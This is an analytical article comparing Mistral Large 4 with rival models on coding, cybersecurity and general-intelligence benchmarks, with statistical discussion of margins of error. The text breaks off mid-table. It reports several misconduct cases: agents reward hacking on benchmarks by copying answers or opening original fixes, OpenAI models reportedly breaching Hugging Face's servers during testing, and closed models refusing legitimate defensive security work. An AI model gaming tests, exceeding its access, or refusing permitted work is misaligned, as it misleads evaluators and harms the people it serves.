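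Across the two sets of results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 is about 8 points ahead of Large 4. The two sets agree closely on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so this comparison is more reasonable than most across harnesses. A cautious estimate of the standard error is about 5 points, so DeepSeek's model is probably better at this kind of task, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Both open-weight models are far behind Claude Opus 5.5, and the gap has grown with the harder tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by about 11 points on version 1.1 (43.9% to 54.6%) and by 26 points in Cognition's results for version 2.0. Kimi K3 fell further than DeepSeek's model, from 44.2% to 17.7%. Cognition changed the prompts' demands, the size of the jobs and the grading criteria at the same time, so it is unclear from the scores which change hurt the open models most.

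### Blind comparisons with Surge AI

Large 4 did better with human raters than on FrontierCode. Mistral had professional annotators rate code from five models on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. The preview of Large 4 came second with an average of 3.74, well behind Claude Opus 5 at 4.22. GLM-5.3 scored 3.60, Kimi K3 3.59 and the older GLM-5.2 3.40.

For the release version, graders saw two answers to the same prompt side by side and chose the better one, again without knowing the models' names. Mistral reports how often they preferred Large 4:

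| Opponent | Share of prompts on which graders preferred Large 4 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the closest open-weight rival, as on FrontierCode, and the chart again shows the original version instead of the 1017 update. If the update improved the model's code as much as its FrontierCode score suggests, Large 4 might lose its 56% majority against it.

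The precision of these win rates depends on the number of prompts, which Mistral's chart does not give. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 5 points, so 64% would be almost three standard errors above an even split, but 56% would be only a little more than one. Reaching two standard errors at 56% would take about 280 prompts. The result against GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 is therefore convincing even with a fairly small sample, while the result against DeepSeek needs a larger one.

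Confirming the preview's 0.14-point lead over GLM-5.3 on the five-point scale would require even more data. If individual ratings typically differ from a model's average by about one point, each model would need roughly 400 ratings before that lead reached two standard errors. Having graders rate all models on the same prompts would reduce this number.

The two tests are weak evidence that the extra three weeks of training widened Large 4's advantage over GLM-5.3. Under the same assumption about the spread of ratings, the preview's lead of 0.14 points corresponds to winning about 54% of side-by-side comparisons, compared with 64% for the release version. But the tests used different formats and may have used different prompts, and people may notice small differences more easily when they see two answers together. Comparing the preview and the release version on the same prompts would give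 much better evidence.

Maier places the preview's test among the results that Mistral produced or commissioned. Hiding the models' names keeps graders from favouring a brand, but it doesn't remove every advantage a sponsor can have. The results also depend on the choice of prompts. If most of them are for short, self-contained programs, for example, the results may be a poor guide to how well the models handle changes to a large existing project.

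### What people notice and what maintainers require

In a blind comparison, a grader can choose the better of two answers even if both contain a serious bug, but FrontierCode gives both a zero if the bug violates a blocker. The open-weight models fail most FrontierCode attempts. On Artificial Analysis's scale, Large 4's 19.7% would mean that it failed at least one blocker on more than 70% of its attempts, and GLM-5.3's score would mean the same. If the comparison prompts were similarly difficult, graders would often be choosing between two changes that a maintainer would reject.

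Preferences can also reflect qualities that FrontierCode doesn't measure, since its criteria apply only to the code that the model leaves in the project. A grader may like an answer because it explains the change clearly, is easier to follow, or fits what the grader had in mind. These qualities are valuable to a programmer who works with the model all day and reads everything it writes.

However, a grader can miss problems that a maintainer would catch. In the jsonschema task, someone who only ran the program would see no difference between the accepted and rejected uses of LOG_WARNING. Someone who didn't know the rest of the project might also overlook a second copy of a bug. A maintainer has more reason to look for both because they will have to work with the code for years.

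Large 4 can therefore win 64% of the comparisons with GLM-5.3 while leading it by only 1.9 points on FrontierCode. If its answers are usually a little better but contain blocking mistakes about as often, graders will prefer them and maintainers will still reject most of them.

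## The Coding Agent Index: second place, one point behind GLM-5.3

Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index combines three benchmarks into one score. The release version of Mistral Large 4 scored 48, which reportedly put it second among open-weight models, one point behind GLM-5.3 and two ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017. The preview had scored 49.8 three weeks earlier, but the apparent decline comes from a change in the index. The release version did much better than the preview on Terminal-Bench.

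### How the index works

Each agent attempts every task three times. Artificial Analysis averages the three attempts at a task, then the tasks within each benchmark, and finally the three benchmarks:

$$\text{index} = \frac{S + T + Q}{3}$$

Here *S* is the score on a software-engineering benchmark, *T* is the score on Terminal-Bench, and *Q* is the score on a set of questions about code. A three-point gain on any one benchmark therefore raises the index by one point. On Terminal-Bench, three points equal about two of the 66 tasks.

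The components change often. According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' methodology, the index went through eight versions between May and November 2026. The last three matter for Large 4:

| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | September to October | October to November | Since November |
| Software engineering | DeepSWE v1.1, 113 tasks | FrontierCode 1.1, 100 tasks | FrontierCode-AA 2.0, 132 tasks |
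| Terminal work | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.1, 66 tasks |
| Questions about code | SWE-Atlas-QnA, 124 tasks | SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, 124 tasks | SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, 124 tasks |
| Judge of the answers | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |

Version 2.0 of the index was in use when Mistral published the weights on 29 October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published the day before, already lists FrontierCode 1.1 among the index's results, and the next version came out in November. But the preview's score of 49.8 includes a DeepSWE score, so it belongs to version 1.5.

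### DeepSWE and SWE-Atlas-QnA

DeepSWE tests whether an agent can make substantial changes to an existing code project. Most of its tasks involve adding new features. One is to let fd, a command-line tool that finds files, sort results by several keys, so that files of the same size could be ordered by name, for example. Automated tests grade the finished change as pass or fail.

Agents working on DeepSWE have no internet access apart from the connection to their model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Indexの方法論*, the Japanese edition of the methodology for version 1.5. Artificial Analysis also blocks search tools that run on a model provider's servers, which an agent could use to get around this restriction. The tests run in a separate environment, so an agent can't pass by altering the one it worked in.

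In SWE-Atlas-QnA, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, agents answer questions about code instead of changing it. For example, an agent might have to trace a setting through several files to explain why a program ignores it. An agent that changes any of the project's tracked files fails the task.

A language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them. The 124 questions have 1,306 criteria in total, or about 10.5 each. This makes the benchmark strict, since an answer with a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria has only about a 60% chance of passing.

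The score also depends on how strict the judge is. If a stricter judge lowered that 95% to 94%, the chance of passing would fall to 54%. For version 2.0, Artificial Analysis replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-6 Luna, had the new judge vote five times on each criterion, and reworded 127 criteria to make the verdicts more consistent. Repeated votes reduce the effect of an occasional odd verdict, but they don't correct for a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

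### Second, tied or first

Sources described Large 4's result in three ways on or soon after 29 October. Artificial Analysis reportedly ranked it second among open-weight models. Mistral called it "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3. Nolan reported in Fortune that Mistral said Large 4 narrowly beat every other open model on the index.

The first two are compatible, because a model can rank second by a margin too small to matter. The third conflicts with Mistral's announcement. Nolan also reported a tie between Large 4 and GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Mistral's announcement puts Large 4 ahead. The two claims may have been swapped, since a narrow lead on Terminal-Bench and a tie on the index would match the announcement.

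Mistral describes its own model generously, calling a one-point deficit on the index a tie but a one-point advantage on Terminal-Bench a lead. The index gap is slightly better evidence of a real difference, because the index draws on more tasks.

### Whether one or two points separate the models

The standard error of the index depends on the standard errors of its three parts. For version 2.0, with 100, 66 and 124 tasks, these are at most 5.0, 6.2 and 4.5 points. The maximum occurs when a model scores 50%, which is not far from what the open-weight models probably scored on most of the components. Treating the three benchmarks as independent gives

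$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sqrt{5.0^2 + 6.2^2 + 4.5^2}}{3} \approx 3.0 \text{ points}$$

It is about 4.3 points for the gap between two models if their scores are also independent. GLM-5.3's lead over Large 4 is less than a quarter of that, and Large 4's lead over DeepSeek's model is less than half.

This overstates the role of chance because all the models face the same tasks. The variation between repeated runs of the same models on the same tasks gives a lower limit. On Terminal-Bench, the standard error for such a rerun was a little over 2 points. If attempts at the other two benchmarks vary about as much from run to run, the standard error would be about 1 point for the index and about 1.4 points for the gap between two models. GLM-5.3's one-point lead is smaller than even this lower limit. Large 4's two-point lead over DeepSeek's model is somewhat larger, but still too small to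 establish which is better.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 in version 2.0 of the index, 14 points more than Large 4. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, since it is more than three times the cautious standard error.

The close scores also conceal a difference in what the models are good at. Subtracting each model's Terminal-Bench result from its index leaves an average for the other two benchmarks:

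| Model | Index | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 49 | 40% | 53.5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 48 | 41% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 46 | 31% | 53.5% |

Because the published scores are rounded, each average could be off by about a point. Outside Terminal-Bench, Large 4 appears slightly behind both rivals, although a two-point difference could again easily be due to chance. Its place ahead of DeepSeek's model therefore comes entirely from Terminal-Bench, and a score of 34% there instead of 41% would have put it behind. A seven-point drop is plausible in a less favourable harness, since Large 4 reportedly scored only 25% in mini-SWE-agent.

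### Why the preview had a higher score

If the preview had matched the release version's 41% on Terminal-Bench, its index would have been about 54 instead of 49.8. The release version scored 48, about 6 points lower.

An index of 48 means the three scores add up to about 144. Subtracting Terminal-Bench's 41 points leaves about 103 for FrontierCode 1.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA together. The preview's 61.7% on DeepSWE and 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA add up to about 121, which is about 18 points higher.

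The switch from DeepSWE to FrontierCode could account for all of them. In Cognition's results for FrontierCode 1.1, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 both scored about 44%. If Large 4 also scored about 44%, its SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA score would be about 59%, almost the same as the preview's score on the older version. Cognition's figures are a reasonable guide because its 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 is close to the 56% that Artificial Analysis measured.

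The new judge may also have contributed, but probably less. If Large 4's score on the questions had dropped by 10 points to about 49%, its FrontierCode score would have to be about 54%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon's 51% and close to Claude Opus 5.5's score. That is hard to believe of a model that only matched the Chinese open-weight models on FrontierCode 2.0.

The harness could also have changed between the two runs, since Mistral doesn't name it for either one. But a different harness isn't needed to explain the lower index, and the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the only component that stayed the same, went up.

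Large 4 may therefore have improved on every benchmark while its index fell. If the extra training had raised only its Terminal-Bench score, the preview would have scored about 44 in version 2.0, compared with 48 for the release version. Comparing the preview's 49.8 with GLM-5.3's 49 would be just as misleading, because it would suggest that the weaker preview was already in first place.

### The November revision

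By 24 November, Artificial Analysis had moved to version 2.1 of the index. Its FrontierCode-AA 2.0 is the firm's own implementation of FrontierCode 2.0. It uses Cognition's tasks and tests, but GPT-6 Luna judges the written criteria.

Closed models lost about four points on the index around this time, with Claude Opus 5.5 falling from 62 to 58 and Gemini 4 Carbon from 59 to 55, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The switch from FrontierCode 1.1 to 2.0 probably explains most of the drop. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56% on version 1.1 and 46% on version 2.0 in Artificial Analysis's runs, and a 10-point drop on one benchmark lowers the index by 3.3 points.

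Open-weight models should have lost more, because their FrontierCode scores dropped further. A rough estimate for three of them combines the FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from the previous sections with an assumed 60% on the questions about code:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Estimated index, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 19.7% | 41% | 40.2 |
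| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 28% | 31% | 39.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.8% | 40% | 39.3 |

These are estimates, not published scores, and they mix FrontierCode results from two set-ups. The 28% comes from Artificial Analysis's Stirrup harness, and the other two come from Cognition's results. The three models are too close to rank meaningfully. If one of them scored 63% instead of 60% on the questions, its index would rise by one point, enough to move it from last place to first or a tie for first.

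Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably overtaken all three, if Moonshot released the weights as planned. If its 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 carries over from mini-SWE-agent to the Coding Agent Index, it gains almost nine index points on Large 4 from that benchmark alone. Large 4 would rank from second to fourth among these four models.

### Whether the index has an audit trail

The confusion over Large 4's two scores is a small example of a wider problem with coding leaderboards. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". It argues that companies use the scores to choose their tools but seldom learn how many tasks are faulty or whether a model had seen the answers in training.

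Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024 and stopped recommending in February 2026. OpenAI found that some tests rejected correct solutions over details such as function names, that others required behaviour the task description didn't mention, and that public solutions had leaked into training data. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice five months later after an audit found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published these findings without saying which tasks were faulty, so nobody else could recalculate the scores.

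The audit trail he describes would show how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed. It would also list any unstated requirements in the tests, describe the precautions against leaks, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, it would give them a separate score.

The Coding Agent Index meets much of this standard. Artificial Analysis publishes its version history, and the Terminal-Bench team explains which tasks it removed and why. Artificial Analysis has also put the full dataset of questions about code and the judge's settings on Hugging Face, so outsiders can look for unfair criteria and repeat the grading.

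FrontierCode is harder to audit because its tasks are private. Lu and colleagues report that maintainers selected the tasks by hand, but outsiders can't verify that or the reported low rate of grading errors. Ganhotra wants private benchmarks to meet the same standard as public ones. A trusted outside reviewer could check a sample of the tasks without publishing them.

Artificial Analysis also publishes each agent's detected rate of reward hacking, or cheating, which is the share of all attempts that would have passed but received zero because the agent cheated. An agent that searches for a solution, finds nothing and then does the work itself still passes. In version 1.5, these checks applied only to Terminal-Bench. Version 2.1 added Cognition's checks for FrontierCode. Under these, an agent that opened the original fix receives zero, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviews less clear cases.

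These checks make it less likely that Large 4 or GLM-5.3 got its Terminal-Bench score by copying answers. They are less effective against memorisation, because a model that learned a solution during training doesn't have to look it up. The judge can catch a model that writes down a result it never computed, but a memorised program would look much like an original one.

The methodology's most important omission for comparing Large 4 with GLM-5.3 is a margin of error for the index. Without one, a reader can't tell that a one-point lead is meaningless. Artificial Analysis could fix this without revealing any private tasks by publishing which numbered tasks each agent solved. Anyone could then calculate how much two models' results overlap, and from that the standard error of the gap.

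Whenever the index's components change, it would also help to have scores for the same model under the old and new versions. A version 2.0 score for the preview would have explained the drop from 49.8 to 48.

An audit might affect the rankings less than the scores, since Buchanan and colleagues' repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 hardly changed the order of the agents. But models as close as Large 4, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 are the most likely to change places, since correcting the grading of two or three tasks could reorder them.

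## The Cyber Index: third among open-weight models

The release version of Mistral Large 4 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which tests how well models find and fix security flaws in software. That put it third among the seven open-weight models in Mistral's own chart, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 with 57 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 56. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding".

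### What the index tests

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Cyber Index on 25 September. It tests how well models do the work of a company's security team, which involves finding security flaws in source code, reproducing them to confirm that they are real, and patching them without breaking anything else. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, for example to steal data. No task requires a model to build a working exploit, which is a program that uses a flaw to attack a system.

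The index combines three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench-AA | Finds a flaw in a real open-source project and patches it | 120, private | Collinear AI |
| DeepsecBench-AA | Finds flaws in the code of open-source applications | Private | Vercel |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Finds, reproduces and patches memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects | 131, from an open dataset of 920 | Berkeley RDI |

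Collinear AI and the web-hosting company Vercel contributed their benchmarks as private test sets. IBM and Nvidia advised on the index's scope and methods. Berkeley RDI is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

CWE-Bench-AA covers all ten categories of the 2025 OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the most serious security risks in web applications. One category is broken access control, which might let a customer of an online shop open another customer's invoices. The task describes an area of concern, and the model has to find the flaw within it. DeepsecBench-AA compares a model's findings with a list of expert-verified flaws, so a model presumably gets no credit for a real flaw the experts missed.

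CyberGym-E2E-AA is narrower. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), the paper behind the benchmark, focuses on memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. It does so partly because these flaws cause many of the critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. They are also easy to grade automatically, because tools called sanitizers make a program crash when it misuses memory. A crash confirms the flaw, and a successful patch stops the crash. The benchmark leaves out the many flaws that don't cause such a crash, including most web security problems.

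The calculations below give the three benchmarks equal weight, as in the Coding Agent Index.

### The scores

Mistral published the scores of the seven open-weight models with the weights on 29 October. The table adds the preview's score, which is unconfirmed.

| Model | Cyber Index | Difference from Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 57 | +6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56 | +5 |
| Mistral Large 4, release version | 51 | – |
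| Mistral Large 4, preview | 50, unconfirmed | −1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50 | −1 |
| Kimi K3 | 41 | −10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 36 | −15 |
| Beam 1.0 | 34 | −17 |

If DeepsecBench-AA is about as precise as a test with 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between two models is at most 3.8 points. Large 4's lead over GLM-5.3 Flash is far too small to show which model is better. Its leads over Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Beam are between 2.6 and 4.5 standard errors, so they are very probably real. DeepSeek's model is 1.6 standard errors ahead of Large 4, and Xiaomi's is 1.3 ahead. Both are probably better than Large 4 on this index, since testing models on the same tasks tends to reduce the standard error of the gap between them.

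Mistral wrote that three more weeks of reinforcement learning had brought "massive improvements" in coding and defensive cybersecurity. The model's Terminal-Bench 4.0 score rose 13 points in one set-up, which supports the claim about coding. Its Cyber Index score rose only one point, if the preview's score is right, and a change that small could easily be due to chance.

GLM-5.3's score of 36 is surprisingly low for a model whose skill at finding flaws led Z.ai to delay releasing its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to use the delay to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. These controls could have lowered the score by making GLM-5.3 decline some of the tasks. For example, GLM-5.3 would fall 14 points behind GLM-5.3 Flash if it declined 55 of the CyberGym-E2E-AA tasks that Flash solved but matched Flash on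 everything else.

This explanation is a conjecture. Artificial Analysis's chart of the index shows "safety blocks" separately from successes, so a large share of blocks for GLM-5.3 would confirm it.

### Which of Mistral's claims the scores support

Two open-weight models score higher than Large 4 on the index, which contradicts Stock's claim. The summary of Mistral's announcement also states that Large 4 "leads open-weight benchmarks in coding and defensive security", but Large 4 is third in the announcement's chart.

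Mistral had been more careful when it introduced the preview. It wrote on 6 October that the model ranked among the top five in the world on the Cyber Index and led the open-weight models from outside China "by a wide margin". The same day, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that the model beat Chinese rivals in some areas, particularly cybersecurity (Kitson, 2026, *Mistral says new AI model outperforms Chinese competitors*).

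Mensch's statement is correct for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 but would be wrong if applied to all Chinese models, at least since DeepSeek's October update.

The scores also give limited support to the claim about models from outside China. The release version is 17 points ahead of Beam, the only other model from outside China in the chart. The chart does not include Muse Spark Open, which Meta released nine days after Mistral made the claim.

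Large 4 could plausibly have ranked in the top five in early October. By the end of the month, two open-weight models were ahead of it, so it could have stayed in the top five only if no more than two closed models also scored higher. This is more likely because several strong closed models score almost nothing on one of the three benchmarks due to refusals.

LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article in the French IT press, concludes that Artificial Analysis's tests prove Mistral right about cybersecurity. That conclusion is fair for the claims from 6 October but not for Stock's. LeMagIT also reports that the security company Orange Cyberdefense plans to test the model in depth.

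Large 4 did much worse on one outside test. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, a leaderboard updated on 25 November, tests agents on finding flaws in 100 private practice systems without access to the source code. Large 4 solved 3 of them and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21. The gap is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to come from luck in the choice of tasks. However, these tasks look more like attacks than those in the Cyber Index, and Large 4's safeguards may have stopped it from attempting some of them. The result doesn't support Stock's broad claim, but it also doesn't show that Large 4 is bad at reviewing code.

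Mistral also quotes the consulting firm Booz Allen, which found that Large 4 matched other leading models' recall on the firm's internal benchmark for source code. Recall is the share of existing flaws that a model finds. It doesn't count false alarms, so a model that flagged every line of a program would have perfect recall. The quotation gives no figure for false alarms.

### Why the 82% is hard to read as skill

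The preview's announcement reports a score of 82% on one of the index's benchmarks and calls it "the highest of any model". Mistral's description of the test, in which a model reproduces a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patches it, fits only CyberGym-E2E-AA. The score equals about 107 of the 131 tasks, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points.

Mistral says Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on this benchmark because they refuse to perform the task. As Maier points out, the result therefore partly measures refusal policy.

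A refusal counts the same as a failed attempt. If a model could solve 90% of the tasks but declined 19 out of every 20, it would score 4.5%. A model that attempted everything and solved only 10% would score more than twice that. Large 4's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is therefore no evidence that it is better at finding or patching flaws.

Other evidence suggests that closed models are more skilled. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes that the most capable models in its evaluations have consistently been closed. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had the cyber ability that leading closed models had reached four to seven months earlier. Large 4 is newer than both, so it may be closer to the best closed models, but a large lead over them would be surprising.

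Adding a closed model's safety blocks to its successes gives the highest score it could have reached without refusing. If that sum is below 82%, Large 4 solved more tasks than that model could have solved even without refusing. Counting only the tasks a model attempts wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the model may decline the tasks that look most dangerous, and these could be harder or easier than the rest.

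Refusals also lower the overall index. With equal weights, a model that scores zero on CyberGym-E2E-AA needs an average of about 77% on the other two benchmarks to match Large 4's 51. If the preview's index was 50, it averaged only about 34% on those two. That average would be 18% if CyberGym-E2E-AA counted for half of the index instead of a third.

Large 4 therefore seems to be much better at memory-safety flaws than at the wider range of problems in the private benchmarks. Part of the difference may come from task difficulty or grading. Memorisation could also contribute, since CyberGym-E2E is the only one of the three with an open dataset. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 appears more balanced. If it also scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, its average on the other two was roughly 45%.

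The closed models' low scores still matter to a security team choosing a model, because a model that declines the work is no help, however skilled it is. The 82% is better evidence that Large 4 is useful for this job than that it is the most capable model.

### Accepting defenders' requests and refusing attackers'

Mistral responds to the point about refusals by arguing that defenders need a model that accepts legitimate work. Security teams often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and the safety filters of closed models can block that step. Mistral also argues that losing access to a model during an incident is itself a security risk. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can set its own rules. Franzen reports that Mistral presents this as protection against changes in a provider's moderation policy.

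A case from July 2026 shows the value of open-weight models in an emergency. OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing, and Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. These refused much of the work, Nolan reports, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. Z.ai's model is Chinese, so the case isn't an argument for Large 4 in particular.

A model that accepts this kind of work might also help attackers. Mistral therefore measured how often six models refuse malicious requests, using the cyber-related prompts from three public test sets. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT consist of harmful requests, while AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for agents that can use tools. Mistral reports these average refusal rates:

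| Model | Malicious cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, release version | 96.6% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B, from Google | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

Mistral says Large 4's rate is the highest it has measured among open models. The lead over Kimi K3 may be due to chance, since with 100 prompts the standard error of the lead would be about 3 points, roughly the size of the lead itself. The difference from DeepSeek V4 Pro is far too large to be due to chance.

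A model can reach a high refusal rate by refusing everything, so the rate means little without evidence that the model still accepts legitimate requests. The preview refused 95% of the malicious prompts but succeeded on 82% of the CyberGym-E2E-AA tasks, so it declined at most 18% of them. If refusals explain GLM-5.3's low Cyber Index score, its safeguards block more legitimate work than Large 4's and also let more malicious requests through.

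Mistral's refusal chart doesn't include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, which leads the Cyber Index. If that model refuses as rarely as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a company could reasonably prefer Large 4 for its stricter safeguards, despite its six-point deficit.

Test prompts are probably easier to recognise than many real attempts at misuse. A request to find a flaw in code can come from the code's owner or an attacker, and the model often cannot distinguish the two. Maier notes that Mistral has seen some cyber misuse in its live traffic and is adjusting the safeguards. Mistral also gives vetted partners and state authorities a version with reduced moderation, which is not part of the open release.

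Anyone can train such refusals away once a model's weights are public, and Maier points out that Mistral's refusal rates don't measure that risk.

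## The redesigned Intelligence Index: eighth among open-weight models

Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026, two days before Mistral published the weights of Large 4. This composite index covers office work, science and general knowledge as well as coding. The preview of Large 4, which had scored 38 on version 4.3, scored 25 on version 5. The release version scored 26 and reportedly ranked eighth among open-weight models, behind seven Chinese ones.

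### Nine evaluations in four groups

The index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, divided into four groups that each count for a quarter of the total. The table gives the weights and task counts from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. "Private" means that the tasks or answers are unpublished.

| Group | Evaluation | What the model does | Tasks | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
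| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Works through linked jobs from office projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files | 91 | 15% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Automates workflows in business software, with no credit if it violates a guardrail | 657 | 5% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers professional questions about long PDF documents | 100 | 5% | No |
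| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source projects to a maintainer's standard | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes jobs in a terminal | 66 | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific research workflows in a terminal | 70 | 15% | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems, with Python to help | 40 | 10% | Yes |
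| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions or declines to answer | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% | No |

Artificial Analysis added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science to the index and switched to revised versions of AA-Omniscience, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam, the source of HLE-Diamond's questions. It removed three older evaluations: GDPval-AA (real-world work tasks), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts).

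The private evaluations make up 60% of the index, up from 20% in version 4.1 and 40% in version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in September.

Two of the evaluations are scored unusually. AA-Briefcase compares models in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. AA-Omniscience contributes two scores, one for accuracy (10% of the index) and one for avoiding hallucinations (5%). The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, so a model can lower it by declining to answer.

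For example, suppose two models each answer 30 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers 42 of the remaining 70 wrongly, a hallucination rate of 60%, and the second answers only 7 wrongly, a rate of 10%. The second, more cautious model scores 2.5 index points higher, even though both gave the same number of correct answers.

### Why the preview fell from 38 to 25

Downing's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026) reports that the preview's score of 38 had already put Mistral Large 4 behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Its score then fell 13 points, to 25, because the index changed, and most other open-weight models fell about as far. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the French outlet ActuIA, counts twelve models with published or announced weights that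 lost 12 to 16 points.

The leading closed models' scores barely fell. The table compares their version 5 scores with those Willison (2026) listed in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* four days before the change.

| Model | Before the change | Version 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | −9 |
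| Best model with released weights | 46 | 32 | −14 |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 38 | 25 | −13 |

The two new evaluations probably explain about half of the preview's fall. Together they make up 30% of the index. Large 4 scored 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0 in Cognition's results, though that was the release version. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the best model with released weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, scored 13%, and most open-weight models scored under 10%. If Large 4 also scored 13%, the two evaluations gave it

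$$0.15 \times 19.7 + 0.15 \times 13 \approx 4.9 \text{ points}$$

The preview's score on the replaced material, which made up 30% of the old index, is missing. If the preview scored 38% on it, the same as its overall index, that material contributed 11.4 points, and replacing it lowered the index by 6.5 points. If the old material was easier and the preview scored 60% on it, replacing it lowered the index by 13 points, which explains the entire fall.

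The same calculation for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a loss of less than 2 points, because its scores of 46% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science are fairly close to its overall score of 58. Small gains on other benchmarks could easily have cancelled that loss.

Harder versions of the older evaluations may account for much of the rest. The CritPt subset, for instance, leaves out 30 of the 70 physics questions because seven frontier models solved them in all five attempts. A model that solves all 30 of those and 61% of the other 40 would drop by 17 points, from 78% on the full set to 61% on the subset. A weaker model that solves 20 of the 30 but only 4 of the 40 would drop by 24 points, from 34% to 10%, because the easy questions make up a larger share of its correct answers.

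The revision of AA-Omniscience matters much less. It lowered models' scores on that benchmark's own index by 2 points on average. Even if both of the benchmark's components in the Intelligence Index fell by that much, a model's Intelligence Index score would drop by 0.3 points.

### Which models are ahead of Large 4

Kimi K3.1 Pro did not yet count as an open-weight model on 29 October, because Moonshot had only announced that it would release the weights. Including it would have put Large 4 ninth instead of eighth.

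A second problem with the count is that one model can have several entries, each at a different reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page lists Large 4 separately at high effort, where it scores 26, and at medium effort, where it scores 23. If every setting counted as a model, a developer could push its rivals down the ranking by offering more settings. It makes more sense to count each model once, at its best setting. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash still count separately because they have different weights.

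The next table shows scores on version 5.0.1 of the index, a small revision. The scores come from *开放权重模型比较*, Artificial Analysis' November comparison of open-weight models. The table lists only some models, so others may rank between those shown.

| Model | Developer | Country | Parameters (active) | Index |
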